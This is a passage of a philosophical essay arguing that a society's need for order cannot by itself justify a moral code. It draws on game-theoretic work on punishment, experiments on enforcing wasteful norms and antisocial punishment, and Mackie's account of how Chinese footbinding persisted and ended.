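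Another reply is to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, as Harsanyi did with preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The gains to A then count for nothing, and the torture produces a total of −9,000. The rule is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the idea that morality exists to manage conflicting preferences. Someone who only wanted to keep the peace would pay close attention to what 999,999 hateful people want. The reason to ignore their hatred is the moral judgement that hatred is a bad reason to hurt anyone.

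The defender answered that even if utilitarianism fails, other objective approaches remain, such as deontology. A deontologist can forbid torture, but she then needs a reason to prefer her arrangement to the utilitarian one. The reason can't be that hers satisfies more preferences or keeps better order, because in this society it does neither.

### How punishment can support almost any rule

A society with such a harmful code may not soon fall apart. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) that punishment can stabilise behaviour that burdens the individual, whether or not the behaviour benefits the group.

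The basic condition is simple, and Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use a version of it. Let *c* be what it costs someone to comply with a rule, *p* what she would lose if everybody punished her for breaking it, and *y* the share of people who actually punish. In a large group, she gets the same benefit *b* from other people's compliance whatever she does. She ends up with *b* − *c* if she complies and *b* − *py* if she doesn't, so she does better to comply when

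*py* > *c*.

The benefit *b* no longer appears, so whether the newcomer should follow a rule doesn't depend on whether following it does anyone any good. Suppose the islanders require every household to burn part of its catch on the beach each evening. The newcomer would lose 2 units by burning the fish and 6 if everyone shunned her. She should burn the fish if more than a third of the islanders would shun her for refusing, or more than two-thirds if they notice only half of all refusals.

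This leaves the question of why anyone punishes. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish rule-breakers provide a public good, so others can exploit them by complying with the rule and leaving the punishing to them. Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy they called moralistic, whose followers comply, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are high enough, nobody gains by being lenient, and the rule can last.

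The result is about which rules can last once they are common, so it doesn't show that every rule is equally likely to catch on. Groups with ruinous rules may also lose out to their neighbours. But this competition would favour rules that help a group survive, which could include rules for raiding other groups or exploiting a minority. In Salahshour's model of linked games, harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones and just as effective at promoting order.

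*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports a mild version of the effect in a public goods game changed so that contributing was wasteful. In groups of four, each unit that a player contributed paid only 0.2 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.8 and the other three gained 0.6 between them. The group therefore did best if nobody contributed. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round when they couldn't punish each other and 3.4 when they could. Over 20 rounds, the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units, not counting the penalties.

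In a second experiment, Abbink and colleagues described the game to other people and paid them for guessing the most common judgement of each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as socially inappropriate, although it was best for the group. They may have been applying a rule of thumb, "do your share", that works well in most situations. If so, the experiment shows only that people enforce a good norm in a situation where it does harm, not that they would enforce any norm whatsoever.

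### A thousand years of footbinding

Harmful customs can last even when nobody sets out to punish those who break them. Gerry Mackie (not the Mackie who wrote about the two soldiers) argued this about Chinese footbinding in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot tightly. The pain was extreme for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The practice began around the imperial palace and spread down the social scale. By 1835 it affected between 50% and 80% of women, depending on the place.

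Gerry Mackie thinks footbinding started as a way for powerful men to keep their many women faithful, but ordinary families kept it up because of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept an unbound bride, and men's families believed that an unbound woman would be unfaithful. Both sides would have been better off marrying without footbinding, but worse off not marrying at all.

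This makes marriage a version of the Hi-Lo game, with footbinding as the low outcome. Suppose a marriage without footbinding is worth 2 to each family, a marriage with it is worth 1, and no marriage is worth 0. If each suitor accepts only one kind of bride, parents should leave their daughter's feet unbound only if they expect more than a third of suitors to want an unbound wife. Parents who expected fewer would bind their daughter's feet even if they hated the practice, adding to the number of bound girls the next family sees.

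Condemning the practice did little to change these expectations. The Manchu conquerors tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with frightening penalties, and failed. Another edict failed in 1847. In 1874, missionaries founded a society for their converts whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise guaranteed that the daughters would have husbands. Later societies spread the idea, and one Chinese association eventually had 300,000 members. In the rural area of Tinghsien, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

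Some evidence counts against the marriage explanation. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) uses data on 7,314 rural women. In most regions, girls with bound feet were not significantly more likely than other girls to marry into a wealthier household, though in Sichuan the link was significant. Of the women interviewed, 99% had married, but only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet, so a woman didn't need bound feet to find a husband. However, these women grew up while the practice was collapsing, and Mackie's theory also predicts that unbound women would find husbands at that stage. The theory also depends on what parents believed about the marriage market, and more than a third of the women linked footbinding to marriage.

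If Mackie is right, footbinding shows that social rationality can sustain a terrible practice. Parents did what seemed best for their daughters, given what everyone else was doing, and together they kept footbinding going for a thousand years. UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* reports his view that parents also practice female genital cutting because they love their daughters, and will stop for the same reason. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had independently invented a pledge against cutting, much like the Chinese pledge against footbinding.

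The way footbinding ended is more encouraging, because the reformers didn't have to give parents new goals. Once enough families had pledged, parents who wanted only a healthy daughter and a good marriage for her had reason to stop. But this worked because the custom was bad for ordinary families on both sides. The members of faction A lose nothing by tormenting B, so a pledge to stop wouldn't benefit them.

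### Punishing people who contribute

Even when everyone would gain from cooperation, people don't always direct their punishments at those who undermine it. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran Fehr and Gächter's public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with the same payoffs and price for punishing. This time the groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and nobody learned who had punished them.

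In every city, some students punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished generous players as harshly as free riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in seven of the cities.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
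| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to contributions. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

Revenge was probably one motive. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next, perhaps because they suspected high contributors of having punished them. Some players may also have wanted to come out ahead, or resented people who made them look bad. Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to say what causes what.

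These students may have been feuding rather than enforcing a code against generosity, so the study isn't direct evidence that societies maintain bad moralities. But it shows that social pressure doesn't always push people towards the common good. A strategically rational newcomer who adapted to her group would learn to give nearly all her tokens in Boston and less than a third of them in Athens, though she would be reasoning equally well in both places.

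### The code a society would be justified in having

A defender can answer all these cases by identifying morality with the code a society would be justified in having, rather than the code it actually has. Copp's and Kitcher's theories both take roughly this form. On this view, footbinding was wrong even when everybody practised it, and Gandhi could be right because British India would have been justified in having different rules.

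This is a great improvement, but the answer now depends on what justifies a code. The table applies four possible standards to the society that torments B.

| A code is justified if | Is the torture permitted? |
|---|---|
| It keeps the society orderly | Yes |
| It satisfies people's preferences best in total | Yes, with the numbers above |
| It satisfies non-malicious preferences best in total | No |
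| Every member could reasonably accept it | No |

A sociologist with enough data could apply the first two standards without making any moral judgements, but those standards permit the torture. The third depends on the judgement that malice shouldn't count. The fourth depends heavily on the word "reasonably". If a code needed everyone's actual consent, B would veto the torture and A would veto a ban on it, so neither code would pass. To get the right answer, we have to judge that losing 9 units to a torturer is a better reason to object than losing 0.01 units of fun. We also have to count B as members, which A might well refuse to do.

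A less demanding standard is what the members of a society would accept if they knew the facts and reasoned clearly. This standard needs no premise about fairness, and many real practices fail it. People believed that footbinding was good for health and fertility, and ordinary families would have been glad to be rid of it. Persecutors often believe false things about their victims, such as that they poison wells, and some of the hatred might fade if the persecutors learned the truth, but perhaps not all of it. In the critic's example, A's members enjoy cruelty, and someone can enjoy cruelty without being wrong about any empirical fact.

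The defender therefore faces a dilemma. If only social facts determine which code is justified, the codes of some appalling societies will count as justified. Including fairness in the standard gives much better answers, but fairness then provides some of the justification that society's need for regulation was supposed to provide.

On the fairness standard, morality would still be social in one respect, because it would concern how people should treat each other. But a single person could be right when everyone else was wrong. Abbink and colleagues similarly note that a moral revolutionary can hold ideals that conflict with those of the whole community, whereas a social norm can't exist unless some community shares it.

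### Obeying a better code than the one in force

The islanders bar widows from the lagoon and take 3 units from anyone who lends a widow a net. Suppose the newcomer has worked out which code the island would be justified in having and is certain that no justified code would include this rule. A widow has just asked to borrow the newcomer's net.

If she is strategically rational and has no special concern for widows, she will refuse, because she would lose 3 units by lending and gain nothing.

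She might still want the rule repealed, since she could be a widow one day. If repeal is worth 50 units to her and lending the net makes it 1% more likely, she can expect to gain 0.5 units by lending, which is less than the 3 she would lose. She would rather let somebody else defy the rule. A pledge that took effect only when most of the island had signed might solve this problem, as it did with footbinding, because the islanders could hardly fine a majority of themselves. But a newcomer who was certain never to marry would have no reason of her own to sign.

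A collectively rational agent, who adds up everyone's payoffs, would reach a different answer. If repeal would be worth 1,000 units to the island as a whole, raising its chance by one percentage point is worth 10, so the agent should lend the net and accept the fine. But in the society that torments B, the same agent would help to continue the torture as long as it raised the total payoff.

A reasonable newcomer would see that widows could never accept the rule, so she wouldn't think she owed it to anyone to obey. It is less clear how much she has to sacrifice when her neighbours enforce it. Earlier we saw that a reasonable person may stop cooperating with someone who defects, but the widow hasn't defected. The other islanders have broken fair terms, and that doesn't weaken her claim. At most, the fine gives the newcomer an excuse for being afraid to help, and 3 units is a weak excuse if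 the widow is starving.

Reformers can be excellent strategists. At his trial for sedition in 1922, Gandhi pleaded guilty and invited the judge to impose the highest penalty. This was shrewd for someone who wanted to discredit British rule and was willing to go to prison for it. But his skill at strategy didn't give him that aim, and an equally shrewd man who cared mainly about his own comfort would have kept his law practice.
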